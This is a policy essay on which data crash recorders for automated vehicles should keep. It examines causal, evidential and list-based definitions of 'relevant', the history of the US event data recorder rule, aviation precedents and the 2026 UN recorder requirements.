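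Somebody still has to choose what goes into the model, and Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, leave that choice to the modeller. They accept that an event can be a cause in one model and not in a closely related one. They regard this as an advantage, because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model describes the world better. An investigator can use their definition to determine whether X caused Y "given all the information relevant to a given scenario", which is almost NHTSA's phrase. But the definition takes the relevant information as its starting point, so it cannot also be used to identify that information.

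Researchers also disagree about how to define a cause. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) sets out twelve formal definitions of what it means for one particular event to cause another, and Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any one definition is right. The disagreement probably matters little for most crashes. Halpern proves that any single fact that passes the but-for test counts as a cause under all three versions of the definition he and Pearl have proposed, and he thinks this is the most common case.

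### Putting the car on the stand

*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents soid, a tool for answering causal questions about a program's decisions. Soid translates the program into logical formulas, and an automatic theorem prover works out what the program did, might have done or would have done under conditions the investigator chooses. One query can cover a range of conditions, such as every position of another car between 1.0 and 1.5 on some axis, so it can replace many simulations.

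In their example, a self-driving car perceives that another car is signalling a right turn and enters a junction without the right of way. The other car drives straight on and they collide. The log is consistent with a reasonable car that relied on the signal, an impatient car that would have gone anyway, and a pathological car that looks for chances to cause crashes, perhaps for insurance fraud. To tell these apart, the investigator asks two questions. The first is whether a different signal could have kept the car where it was, and the answer is yes only for the reasonable car. The second is whether the car would have waited if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling. Only the pathological car would have waited, to bait the other car into crossing its path.

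All three cars would have left the same log, so an investigator could not distinguish them using any record of sensors and commands. The investigator also needs the program, and Judson and colleagues assume that whoever controls it will hand it over.

The three hard cases show how much soid depends on its starting log, which describes the world as the car perceived it. The unseen pedestrian is not in that log. An investigator could add her by hand and ask whether the car would have braked. If it would have, the planner was not at fault, but the investigator still would not know why the perception software missed her. To explain that, soid would have to analyse how the perception software processes raw lidar signals. Judson and colleagues tested soid on a simulated car and acknowledge that their method needs much more computation than ordinary testing.

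The investigator cannot use soid to replay the three weeks with the lidar straight, because the imagined history must match the real one up to a chosen critical moment. The investigator can still correct the cyclist's position at that moment and ask whether the car would have slowed. If it would have, the position error mattered, but this does not test the effect of what happened in the garage. The remote instruction is easier to test if the log contains it, since the investigator can remove it and ask whether the taxi would have stayed put.

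Judson and colleagues assume that no program can compute what is relevant. A person picks the critical moment and the scenarios after the crash, so causal relevance has much the same weakness as Rule 401 when used as a rule for recorders.

### Drawing the causes in advance

A manufacturer could try to overcome this by drawing a diagram of possible causes before any crash happens, as Kacianka and colleagues proposed in a 2020 paper. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Engineers can then use the rules of causal inference to find which variables an investigator must know to measure one variable's influence on another, and log only those.

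Their worked example is a drone that crashes in bad weather, in which its pilot had no permission to fly. In their diagram, the weather may influence the pilot, and the permission may influence the take-off. They find that the log needs only the pilot's decision, the take-off, the flight and the crash. The weather can be left out because, in the diagram, it can cause the crash only through the pilot.

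An investigator who had only this log would blame the pilot even if a real gust of wind had brought down the drone. Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner acknowledge that engine failure is impossible in their model, and that anyone who wants to consider it must extend the model. Any cause that the drafter leaves out of the diagram is also likely to be missing from the log.

The method still improves on leaving "relevant" undefined, because its assumptions are written down. An inspector can compare the log with the diagram, and outside engineers can object to the diagram before anyone is hurt. In the tilted lidar case, a reviewer might well ask why no arrow runs from the last calibration to the detected positions. In the unseen pedestrian case, a reviewer could ask how the log would reveal a person who was present but undetected, which would require raw sensor data.

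### Everything the software read or produced

Under a data-flow definition, an item is relevant if the driving software read it or produced it. In the model that treats an ADS as a program moving from state to state, this covers the inputs, the commands, the messages between programs and the chance effects. Of the five definitions, this one is closest to "ideally everything", which is how Cooper and Levy read NHTSA's sentence.

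Manufacturers can apply this definition without predicting any crash, because their engineers know which channels the software uses. Inspectors can check compliance by comparing those channels with the log of a test drive, or by re-running the software on the log to see whether it produces the same commands.

Computer scientists have long replayed logs in this way to find which machine in a network is at fault. *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on auditing groups of autonomous programs, points out that replay cannot show that a machine was at fault if it correctly ran flawed software.

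That limit matters for the unseen pedestrian. A replay would match the log because the software worked as designed, so an auditor looking only for mismatches would find none. The definition still works here because the log includes the raw lidar signals, and a person or a better detector can find her in them. If she had been in a blind spot, the software would have read nothing about her, and the log would contain nothing about her either.

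In the tilted lidar case, the log holds the angle the software assumed but not the true angle, which the software never read. Investigators might still work out the true angle, for example if signposts appear consistently to one side of where the cameras or the map place them. They would learn that the lidar was tilted, but not when that happened or who did it. In the taxi case, the log holds the instruction and the video the car sent, but not the picture on the employee's screen, which may have arrived late or blurred.

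According to Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner, Uber's developers had disabled the car's collision avoidance function because it interfered with the computer's control. A function that is off reads and produces nothing, so it leaves no entry in a log of data flows, although its absence may be the most important fact about the crash. The log would also need to record which functions were switched off.

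The obvious objection to logging everything is volume, since logging uses computing power that the car also needs for driving. The *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (2026) rejects logging everything for a different reason, which is that evidence must be relevant and understandable to help anyone establish legal responsibility. This second objection is weaker for crashes, because investigators can search through too much data afterwards, with better tools if necessary, but they cannot recover data that the car never kept.

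### A fixed list of questions

A regulator could instead decide which questions a log must answer, and define relevant information as whatever is needed to answer them. In *Designing Log Architectures for Legal Evidence*, Le Métayer, Mazza and Potet (2010) argue that designers of computer systems should plan from the start for the evidence that a later dispute will require. In *Log Design for Accountability*, Butin, Chicote and Le Métayer examine what this means for companies that handle personal data, and find that recording every event may not be enough.

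In an example from Butin and colleagues, a bank has agreed to post a customer two letters, one by 28 May with the PIN for a new card, and one by 30 May saying that the card is ready to collect. On 29 May an auditor finds a single letter in the log, posted on 26 May. The bank has kept its promises so far if that letter contained the PIN, but the PIN is late if the letter was about collecting the card. The auditor cannot tell which, even though the log includes every event, because nothing links the letter to the promise it fulfilled. Butin and colleagues would number each obligation and log that number when the bank acts on the obligation. A car's log could similarly store, with each brake command, a reference to the detection that led to it.

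This definition fits the idea of a sufficient log, one that leaves only a single answer to a stated question. But a regulator has to apply it to the log as a whole, because testing items one at a time brings back the but-for problem. Suppose an item counted as relevant only if removing it would leave a question unanswered. In the earlier example of the two messages, either the message order or the saved brake commands would be enough to show the late braking. If the recorder keeps both, the question can still be answered after removing either one, so neither counts as relevant, and a manufacturer could argue for dropping both.

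In the hard cases, what must be recorded depends on how the questions are worded. A log showing an empty road fully answers "What objects did the ADS detect?", even though the ADS missed the pedestrian. Answering "What was in front of the car?" requires raw sensor data. The tilted lidar is covered only if the questions include when each sensor was last calibrated, by whom and with what result.

The remote instruction also raises the question of whose logs are needed. Butin and colleagues describe a bank that sends a customer a text message, which never arrives because of a fault at the phone company. The bank's log shows only that it tried to send the message, so they suggest that logs may have to include communication with the other company, or that the other company's logs should be open to inspection. For the taxi, this would mean that the control centre has to keep records too. Kacianka,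 Ibrahim and Pretschner list what investigators need when a decision passes through an organisation: who was accountable for it, whom they consulted, what was discussed and who was told afterwards.

Butin and colleagues' distinction between audits and forensic investigations sets a limit on this approach. When auditors check whether a company followed known rules, the company can fit its logs to those rules. Forensic investigators deal with events that nobody foresaw, so keeping as much as possible can be reasonable. Crash investigation involves both known and unforeseen questions. Some come up nearly every time, such as how fast the car was going and who was in control. But in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) expect that automated driving will give investigators more unforeseen matters to learn about, some involving proprietary data.

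Manufacturers could apply a list of questions in advance, but they would have to argue that their log answers each one. An inspector could test that argument by looking for two possible crashes that would leave the same log but have different answers to a question on the list. Butin and colleagues expect the list to change, and think that lawyers and managers should revise it together with engineers.

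### A fixed list of data elements

The simplest definition is a list of data elements, such as speed, with anything not on the list treated as irrelevant. Manufacturers know exactly what to build, and an inspector can check whether a file contains each element at the right sampling rate. Nobody has to judge causes or probabilities.

When the recording requirement is a list, its drafters decide in advance what is relevant, and anything they wrongly leave out may go unrecorded in every car. Remote instructions and calibration dates are easy to list once somebody has thought of them. A pedestrian the car failed to detect is harder to cover, because a list that includes "detected objects" but no raw sensor data would omit her.

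Lists of required data also depend on how cars work when the lists are written. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report that end-to-end approaches are becoming predominant in planning. In an end-to-end design, a neural network is trained to do in one step what separate programs used to do, and it may never produce a list of objects. A manufacturer of such a car could leave "detected objects" blank and claim to comply. If the regulator had published the question that element was meant to answer, such as whether the car responded to the person in front of it, an inspector could ask what data would now answer it. The cleaning-robot paper's advice to make logs both standardised and extendable would also help.

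Definitions based on data flows or data elements are the easiest for inspectors to check, but they don't use the word "relevant". Evidence law and causation capture the word's ordinary meaning, but those definitions can be applied only once the crash is known. A list of questions comes closest to being both easy to check and true to that meaning, and a regulator could derive the data elements from it. Because the list will miss something, it would be prudent to require some raw sensor data too, whether or not it is needed to answer any of the questions.

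### Where the event begins

The word "event" is just as vague. As Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe it, investigators collect facts, put them in chronological order and then build a chain of causes. How far they go depends on their resources and the information they need. Police officers often stop once they have filed a report on the scene, the damage and any traffic violations.

A chain of causes has no natural starting point, and the choice of one can change who seems responsible. In a causal model, the modeller takes whatever happened before that point as given. If the tilted lidar's event begins five seconds before the impact, the tilt is a condition of the car, and the question is why the ADS didn't notice it. If the event begins three weeks earlier, it includes the garage's mistake.

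A rule could fix the start in several ways:

- A set number of seconds before impact is easy to build and check, but arbitrary. The indecision before the Tempe crash lasted more than six seconds, so a five-second record would miss its beginning.
- The last moment at which braking could have prevented the crash is less arbitrary, but often too late. A car at speed v that can brake at a rate a reaches this point v/2a seconds before an unbraked impact. With braking at 7 metres per second squared, that is 1 second at 50 km/h and 2 seconds at 100 km/h.
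- The moment when the hazard first became detectable fits the purpose best. But the recorder can't identify it for the unseen pedestrian, because as far as the software was concerned there was no hazard.

Different kinds of data can have different starting points. Speed and sensor signals change constantly, and keeping weeks of them would be very expensive. A calibration result, a software version or a function's switched-off status stays the same until someone changes it, so a single dated entry covers the whole period. If the rule requires the latest such entry, however old, the record will cover the tilted lidar even though the time-series data go back only seconds. For the remote instruction, the record should start with the taxi's request for help, which may have come several minutes before the answer.

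### Whether a near miss counts

The 2016 guidance recommended recording near-miss data and the 2017 guidance did not. The definitions of relevance are little help in deciding which was right. Under Rule 401, no evidence about a near miss is relevant, because there is no lawsuit. Under Halpern's definition, a cause and its outcome must both have happened, so a crash that did not occur has no causes. An investigator would have to choose an outcome that did happen, such as the car passing within half a metre of a person, and someone would have to set that distance.

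The example of the two messages shows a good reason to include near misses. The car has the same design in both runs, but it stops just short of the pedestrian in one and hits him in the other. A rule limited to crashes would let it discard the data from the run in which it stopped.

Near misses are difficult to recognise, however, especially the ones that would be most useful to record. If a car passes 20 centimetres from a pedestrian it has not detected, it doesn't brake hard or give a warning, so nothing prompts the recorder to save the data. The near misses that a car can recognise by itself are mostly those in which its perception worked, so a collection of them would make the ADS look better than it is. Saving some stretches of driving at random, or when a person outside the car reports an incident, would reduce this bias.

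Near misses can become evidence after a later crash, although a regulator concerned only with accountability might reasonably leave them out because nobody was harmed. The car with the tilted lidar may have passed other cyclists much too closely during its three weeks on the road. Once it has hit a cyclist, those earlier passes help to show how long the fault had existed and whether the operator should have noticed it, so they are also relevant under Rule 401.

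## How have regulators specified crash recorders before?

US regulators have already turned a general purpose into a list of data elements once, for the recorders in ordinary cars. NHTSA issued that rule, Part 563 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in 2006 and has since amended it. NHTSA (2011) states its purpose as helping to ensure that recorders store data "valuable for effective crash investigations" and for analysing how safety equipment performed. "Valuable" is no more precise than "relevant", but the rule also specifies the data elements, sampling rates, trigger and recording window, which the 2016 guidance on automated vehicles left open.

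### How the rule works

Part 563 covers cars and other light vehicles weighing up to 3,855 kg fully loaded and 2,495 kg empty, but only if the manufacturer has chosen to fit a recorder. When NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2006) introduced the rule, about 64% of new light vehicles had a recorder, and NHTSA saw no need to require them in the rest. Ford, GM and several safety groups warned that regulating only the vehicles with recorders would encourage manufacturers to leave them out. But by the 2021 model year, 99.5% of new light vehicles had a recorder that met the rule, according to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024).

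Every recorder must store 15 elements. Three describe how hard the crash was, using delta-V, the change in the vehicle's velocity during the impact. Another three record speed, accelerator position and whether the brake was on in the seconds before the impact. The others deal with the driver's seat belt, the airbags and the recording itself. The rule also lists 30 further elements, such as steering input. Most of these apply only if the manufacturer already stores them, and it must then follow the rule's format.

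The rule also defines an "event" as anything that changes the vehicle's velocity by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or that sets off an airbag or a similar device. Until an event occurs, the recorder keeps overwriting a few seconds of data in temporary memory. It then copies the data to permanent memory and, if an airbag has fired, locks the file. The definition works because it refers only to things the car can measure.

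Each data element has a required range, accuracy and resolution, but the timing requirement is loose. A value labelled as one second before the crash may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before impact and the impact. At 50 km/h a car travels 15 metres in that interval. Such data can show that a driver braked at some point, but not the order of two software messages a few milliseconds apart.

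The data must survive the frontal and side crash tests that NHTSA already requires, and must remain readable for ten days afterwards. Accelerator position and brake status are exempt, because testers crash the cars with the engine off. NHTSA first proposed that manufacturers publish enough technical detail for anyone to build a tool to read the data, but instead required them to ensure that such a tool is on sale within 90 days of the vehicle's first sale. Under a 2015 law, the data belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and others need consent, a court order or another legal exception to retrieve them.

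### The dispute over how many elements to require

NHTSA published its proposal in 2004 and relaxed nearly all of it before adopting the rule two years later.

| | Proposed, 2004 | Adopted, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Elements required in every recorder | 18 | 15 |
| Elements required under certain conditions | 24 | 30 |
| Recording before the crash | 8 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Recording of delta-V or acceleration during the crash | 0.5 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
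| Impacts recorded in one crash | 3 | 2 |
| Trigger (change in velocity) | 0.8 km/h in 20 ms | 8 km/h in 150 ms |
| Accuracy of acceleration data | ±1% | ±5% |
| Data readable after a crash test | 30 days | 10 days |

Several manufacturers had objected that the list was too long. The recorder is usually part of the airbag controller, and GM argued that storing so much data could interfere with the controller's main job of protecting the people in the car. A trade association of car makers proposed a minimum of eight elements. The consumer group Public Citizen wanted a far longer list and pointed to an IEEE project that had listed 80 elements. An insurers' association asked for elements covering radar, cameras and other equipment that monitors the road, which is roughly what an investigator of an automated vehicle's crash would want today.

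NHTSA replied that the 80 elements were a dictionary of everything that recorders could store, and that nobody had recommended recording them all. It would require only the most important ones, at minimal cost. In practice this meant staying close to what manufacturers already recorded. NHTSA estimated that its final rule would cost at most 17 cents per vehicle, whereas one additional accelerometer could have cost $20. Requiring more elements would also make the file larger and less likely to be complete, because the recorder writes it to permanent memory after the impact, when the car may have lost power.

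NHTSA dropped engine speed from the required list because investigators can generally infer it from the accelerator pedal, and the force of the airbag's deployment because they can work it out from the timing. It also replaced acceleration with delta-V, the total change in speed. Some recorders sampled acceleration every 2 milliseconds and others sampled delta-V every 10, so acceleration took five times as much data. Delta-V was also more reliable in NHTSA's tests, since a loosely mounted sensor that rings during a crash distorts it less than the acceleration trace. This was a sound way to decide what log is sufficient, because NHTSA chose the smallest record that would show how severe the crash was.

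Several commenters asked NHTSA to include the date and time, the location or the vehicle's identification number, so that investigators could tie a file to a particular crash. NHTSA refused because it wanted the data for "composite analysis", meaning trends across many crashes. The file instead contains the number of times the recorder had been powered up by the time of the crash, and the reading tool adds the number at the time of download. If the two numbers are close, the file probably belongs to the latest crash. That is enough for statistics, but it would work poorly in a dispute over responsibility. In the invented case of the driverless taxi that received a bad instruction from its control centre, investigators would need clock times to match the car's record with the centre's.

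NHTSA also weakened the conditional list. The proposal required the listed elements if the vehicle could measure them. The final rule requires nearly all of them only if the recorder stores them permanently, so a manufacturer can avoid the requirement by not storing the data. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, objected that different cars would yield different evidence. NHTSA accepted these differences so that manufacturers would be free to develop their recorders.

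NHTSA had better evidence for some of the cuts than for others. Research had shown that recording for 250 milliseconds captures the maximum delta-V 95% of the time, while 150 milliseconds is not enough. Crash statistics supported recording two impacts instead of three, since about 580,000 vehicles a year had exactly two significant impacts and only about 6,000 had more. To justify cutting the pre-crash recording from 8 seconds to 5, NHTSA cited the load on memory and processors and said it did not believe the data would be much less useful. It offered no measurements of how long the events leading to a crash last.

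### From 5 seconds to 20

Congress asked for those measurements in the FAST Act, a 2015 transport law. NHTSA commissioned a study from Virginia Tech that focused on rear-end crashes, intersection crashes, and crashes in which a vehicle leaves the road. Together these make up about 70% of passenger vehicle crashes.

In the first phase, researchers looked at existing recorder files to see how often five seconds was too short. NHTSA reports that the files missed the start of the driver's steering in 80% of the rear-end crashes, 64% of the intersection crashes and 88% of the road departures. These files could not show how much longer a recording should be, because most of them stopped at five seconds. In the second phase the researchers therefore turned to two studies that had recorded people's everyday driving continuously. They measured the time from the start of the driver's actions to the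 end of the manoeuvre:

- For rear-end situations, the median was 4.5 seconds, and 90% took no more than 12.3 seconds.
- For intersections, the median was 12.6 to 15.1 seconds, depending on the number of lanes, and the 90% figure was 16.0 to 18.6.
- For drifting out of a lane and recovering, the median was 3.2 seconds and the 90% figure 6.0.

Intersections largely determined the result. Without them, 12.3 seconds would have been enough to cover 90% of cases.

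NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2022) proposed 20 seconds of data at 10 samples a second, up from 5 seconds at 2 samples a second. The final rule of December 2024 adopted both figures for seven elements, including speed, accelerator, brake and steering. At the old rate, a recorder could miss a driver pressing and releasing the brake between two samples. The two changes raise the number of samples for each element from 11 to 201.

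SAE's committee on event data recorders objected that the study had measured how long drivers act, not how much data investigators need to find a cause. It also pointed out that some older recorders registered steering only in steps of 16 degrees, so a gentler turn looked like no turn at all. GM said that eight seconds, which its newest recorders already stored, was more than enough. These criticisms of the first phase are fair, but they do little to justify the five-second window. A car that takes 13 seconds to approach and cross an intersection will have started its approach well before a five-second recording begins, whatever the steering sensor can detect. For automated vehicles, the study's more important weakness is that it timed human drivers. Nobody measured how long before a crash an ADS typically makes the mistake that leads to it.

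Many commenters thought that recording new data elements would be more useful than recording for longer. The NTSB noted that fully understanding crashes involving driver assistance systems would require more pre-crash data than the rule does. The insurer State Farm suggested that vehicles should at minimum record all available information relevant to the crash, which nearly repeats the wording of the department's 2017 guidance. NHTSA answered that new elements were outside the scope of the rulemaking because Congress had asked only about duration.

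The new window was due to apply to vehicles built from September 2027. Manufacturers petitioned for more time, saying that many recorders needed more memory and larger capacitors, which supply power for saving the data if the crash cuts off the battery. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a final rule published in May, delayed the start by a year and phased in the requirement, which now applies to 25% of each manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles from September 2028, 50% from September 2029, 75% from September 2030 and all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until September 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until September 2033. A new car not yet covered may still record only five seconds at two samples a second.

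One reason for the delay was that recorders remain optional. The manufacturers' main trade group said that some companies might switch their recorders off if they could not redesign them in time, and NHTSA cited this risk to justify the phase-in. Manufacturers had not removed their recorders, the outcome warned of in 2006, but the possibility that they might gave them leverage over the timetable. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposed the delay, pointing out that full compliance would come more than a decade after the deadline Congress had set.

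### How recorder lists grow

In aviation, the list of required data has improved through use. In the late 1950s, US rules required large airliners to record five parameters (aviation's term for data elements): time, altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration. These show the aircraft's path, much as an EDR shows a car's motion, but not what the pilots or the control surfaces did. Boeing 737s crashed near Colorado Springs in 1991 and near Pittsburgh in 1994, and neither plane's recorder stored the position of the rudder. The NTSB took until 1999 to conclude that the Pittsburgh plane's rudder had most likely moved opposite to the pilots' command.

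In 1997, during that investigation, the Federal Aviation Administration raised the requirement to 88 parameters for airliners built after August 2002, with smaller increases for many older ones. The longer list includes the positions of the rudder and of the pilots' controls for it, so investigators can compare what the crew asked for with what the aircraft did. Investigators of an ADS crash need to make the same comparison between what the system planned and what its actuators did. The drawback of expanding the list this way was that each gap became obvious only during an investigation, and aircraft already in service recorded fewer parameters until they were retrofitted.

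The NTSB later extended its work on recorders to railways and ships. In the United States, the lead locomotive of a train that runs faster than 30 miles per hour must have a recorder that keeps the last 48 hours of data, which mostly avoids the problem of choosing a time window. International rules have required voyage data recorders on passenger ships and large cargo ships since the 2000s. These record bridge audio and the ship's radar display. The radar record is perhaps the closest precedent for recording what an ADS perceived, since it shows investigators what the crew could have seen on their instruments.

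The required list for cars, by contrast, has stayed at 15 elements for twenty years. NHTSA said in 2006 that it might reconsider as technology advanced, but its largest revision since then changed only how long and how often recorders sample. According to NHTSA, some 2021 vehicles store elements the rule doesn't require, including the status of automatic emergency braking, adaptive cruise control, and forward collision and lane departure warnings. GM counted 46 pre-crash elements in its latest recorder.

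NHTSA has also run a benchmarking study of recorder files from its Crash Investigation Sampling System, which investigates a sample of crashes in detail. The study examines which elements manufacturers record beyond those that Part 563 requires, now that driver assistance systems have spread. This is a sensible first step towards a longer list because it shows what is already practical, but it can find only data that some manufacturer already stores. To learn which missing data would have explained a crash, as the missing rudder position would have, NHTSA would have to start with the crashes that investigators failed to explain.

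Europe has gone further in both coverage and content. Under UN Regulation 160, the international standard for event data recorders, new types of car and light van in Europe have needed a recorder since July 2022, and all new ones since July 2024. The regulation lists 23 mandatory pre-crash elements, and an amended version that took effect in July 2024 adds elements for modern safety technology. It requires at least 5 seconds of pre-crash data at 2 samples a second, as do China, Japan and South Korea, which is a shorter window than the new American one. European recorders will therefore tend to capture more quantities over less time. Which is better depends on what investigators need to know. A 20-second speed trace may show that a car ran through a stop sign, while the status of its emergency braking may show why it did not stop for a pedestrian.

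### What the car rule cannot show about an ADS

Part 563 was written for a car with a driver, and several of its elements lose their meaning without one. It defines the accelerator element as the acceleration the driver requested, measured at the pedal, and the brake element as the status of a device that detects whether someone pressed the brake pedal. If an ADS brakes hard electronically, without moving the pedal, the recorder could correctly record that the accelerator was at zero and the brake was off while the speed fell from 50 km/h to 20 km/h. An investigator reading the file would see that the car slowed, but not that the ADS had commanded the braking.

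None of the required data elements describe what the ADS detected or decided. In the hypothetical case of the unseen pedestrian, a complete Part 563 file would show only a car travelling at a steady speed, even if the recording were extended to 20 seconds.

Part 563 excludes audio and video, some of the most useful evidence, from its definition of event data. Camera images would not count even if a manufacturer saved them alongside the required data. The exclusion is reasonable for a small module inside an airbag controller, but regulators could not add raw camera data to the required elements without first changing the definition of an event data recorder.

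The recorder may also save no file when a car hits a pedestrian. Suppose an 1,800 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h and the two then move at the same speed. By conservation of momentum, the impact slows the car by about 50 × 75 / 1,875 = 2 km/h. Braking at 7 metres per second squared would take off another 3.8 km/h in 150 milliseconds. The total of 5.8 km/h is still below the 8 km/h trigger. Without braking, the car would have to be travelling at 200 km/h to reach it. Below the trigger, the recorder is allowed to overwrite the data unless an airbag or similar device fires.

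In 2006, NHTSA refused a request from Hyundai and Kia to limit recording to crashes in which the airbags deployed, because it also wanted to know about crashes in which they should have deployed and did not. The same reasoning would favour recording collisions that an ADS failed to notice. During the 2022 rulemaking, one commenter warned that the recording threshold might miss collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, and two insurance research bodies suggested that automatic emergency braking should also trigger recording. NHTSA treated both points as outside the scope of the rulemaking.

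When NHTSA proposed in November 2025 to delay the 20-second window, an IEEE group asked it to adopt a standard for recorders that show whether a person or the ADS was driving. NHTSA declined for now in its final rule of May 2026, describing these recorders and EDRs as "distinct systems with separate regulatory trajectories".

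## What must automated vehicles record under current rules?

UN rules already require a recorder like the one the IEEE group had in mind. This recorder, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), is separate from the EDR, and its first version recorded little more than whether a person or the system was driving. In June 2026 a UN forum approved rules requiring a much fuller record, which adds the vehicle's movements, the objects it detected and camera images. These rules do not yet bind any manufacturer.

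### A log of who was driving

UN Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021, introduced the DSSAD. It covers level 3 automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on motorway-like roads. The regulation at first allowed speeds only up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. According to the regulation's introduction, reproduced by the automotive data company MarkLines, the system must manage all situations, including failures, while it is on. The driver can override it at any time. If the driver does not respond properly to a request to take over, the system must be able to stop the car.

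Control can therefore pass between car and driver in several ways, and the DSSAD has to document each of them. It makes an entry when the system:

- switches on or off
- asks the driver to take over
- reduces or suppresses the driver's input
- starts or finishes an emergency manoeuvre
- starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, typically slowing the car to a stop because nobody has taken over
- detects a collision, or receives the signal that triggers the EDR
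- has a severe failure, or detects one elsewhere in the car

The amendment that raised the speed limit also added entries for lane changes.

Each entry has a date, a time and, where there is one, a reason. If the system switched off, the log shows whether the driver used the off switch, turned the wheel, braked or accelerated. If the system prompted the driver to take over, the log shows whether the prompt was planned (at a motorway exit, for instance) or was caused by an unexpected event, a system failure, or a missing or unbelted driver. The manufacturer must also be able to identify the software version in use at the time.

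A footnote in the regulation suggests that the log have room for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use. At 20 bytes each, those entries would fill only 50 kilobytes. The DSSAD can therefore log these events throughout every drive and overwrite the oldest only when it runs out of room, whereas an EDR saves only a few seconds of data when triggered.

This log is usually enough to establish whether the system was driving. In Great Britain, that may also decide who is liable. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a report by the British transport research company TRL, explain that if the record confirms the ADS was in control, the manufacturer or other company authorised to answer for the vehicle would be legally liable, rather than the person on board. Assigning legal responsibility by who was driving requires a far smaller log than assigning it by what caused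 the crash.

Timing can still be a problem when control changes just before an impact, because the regulation requires times only to the nearest second, accurate to within a second. Suppose a driver grabs the wheel at 130 km/h and the car then hits a stationary lorry, with the override logged at 14:02:07 and the collision at 14:02:08. If the recorder drops fractions of a second, the true gap could be from almost nothing to almost two seconds, in which the car would travel 72 metres. The driver might have taken control 70 metres from the lorry, with a chance to steer around it, or one metre away, with none. If both events fall within the same second, the log must show which came first, but not by how much.

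The log also contains nothing about the road, so an entry for an emergency manoeuvre records that the system reacted but not what it reacted to. In the invented case of the unseen pedestrian, the log would record that the system was on and, if the car detected the impact, that it had hit something.

### The rules approved in June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, adopted two regulations under separate treaties. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members generally approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. UN Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement whose members, including the United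 States, consider writing the agreed rules into their own law.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives the agreement's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. The UN News report had said it would take effect in about a month. GTR 26 did not need the six-month wait, but it is not binding until a country puts it into national law.

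A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told the forum that both texts rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough) and monitoring after sale. The remarks are reported in a session report in *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects and summarises the forum's documents. Under this approach, the recorder's data is needed both for crash investigation and for regulators to check whether the manufacturer's safety claims hold up on the road.

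Vehicles must carry a DSSAD so that "safety-relevant data is recorded and available for oversight", according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (Global Issues, 2026), a reprint of the UN News report. "Safety-relevant" alone would be as vague as NHTSA's "relevant to the event", but the drafters went further than NHTSA by attaching an annex on the recorder to each text, Annex 8 in Regulation 185 and Annex 6 in GTR 26.

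#### Events and time series

The UN's working group on recorders also wrote a guidance document, which describes two kinds of record. As summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the recorder must keep time-stamped events, much as under Regulation 157. These include switching the ADS on or off, its fallback responses (what it does when it can't continue normally), and leaving the operational design domain (the roads, speeds and weather for which the manufacturer designed the ADS). When triggered by an event such as a collision, the recorder must also save time-series data on the vehicle's movement and information from its sensors.

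Chen and Hynd say the fuller recorder should add to the old one the status of the person operating the vehicle, their use of the controls, road conditions, and faults in the ADS, its sensors or the rest of the vehicle. They also want it to log the lights, signals and braking that the ADS initiates, which would show how the vehicle dealt with other road users.

Suppose a car on a motorway enters fog that its ADS was not designed for. The ADS prompts the driver to take over, gets no response, and slows the car to a stop in its lane, where a van hits it from behind. The time-stamped events would show the order of these steps, even if they took a minute. The time-series data would show how sharply the car slowed in the last few seconds before the crash and whether its hazard lights were on. An investigator would need the events to judge the decision to stop, and the time series to judge whether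 the van's driver had fair warning.

Britain's Department for Transport gave the group an example of a slow handover from a collision investigated by the NTSB. According to the group's papers on GlobalAutoRegs, a first alert lasted five seconds and a second lasted eight before a third told the driver to put their hands on the wheel. A recorder that saved only the last few seconds before impact could miss the first alerts, but a list of time-stamped events would include them if each alert counted as an event.

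#### Detected objects

The UN group also considered recording what the ADS detects, which the American EDR rule leaves out, but it had to decide what counts as a detected object. Germany submitted comments on this in March 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) lists a joint proposal from February 2026 by the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK on "detected objects" and the precision of data elements. The group approved a definition of detected objects that month.

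The definition of "detected" matters because perception software may pick up a faint shape, drop it, pick it up again, and label it first a bicycle and then unknown. If "detected" covers only objects the software has confirmed, the log will omit the shape while it was unconfirmed, which may be the period an investigator most needs to examine. A definition that covers every candidate will fill the log with reflections and plastic bags.

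GRVA, the committee above the recorder group, faced a similar problem in May 2026 with the term "other road user". The organisation Sentient Futures proposed that the term include animals. The experts noted that the draft already described animal behaviour as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some questioned whether an ADS should have to respond to insects, for example. They left the question for a later meeting.

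#### Mandatory images

The most important addition is probably visual images. In April 2026 the drafters corrected the recorder annex to make images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Weeks before the vote, the passage was still in square brackets, which UN drafters use to mark unsettled text. GRVA removed the brackets in May, and the final version in June incorporated its changes.

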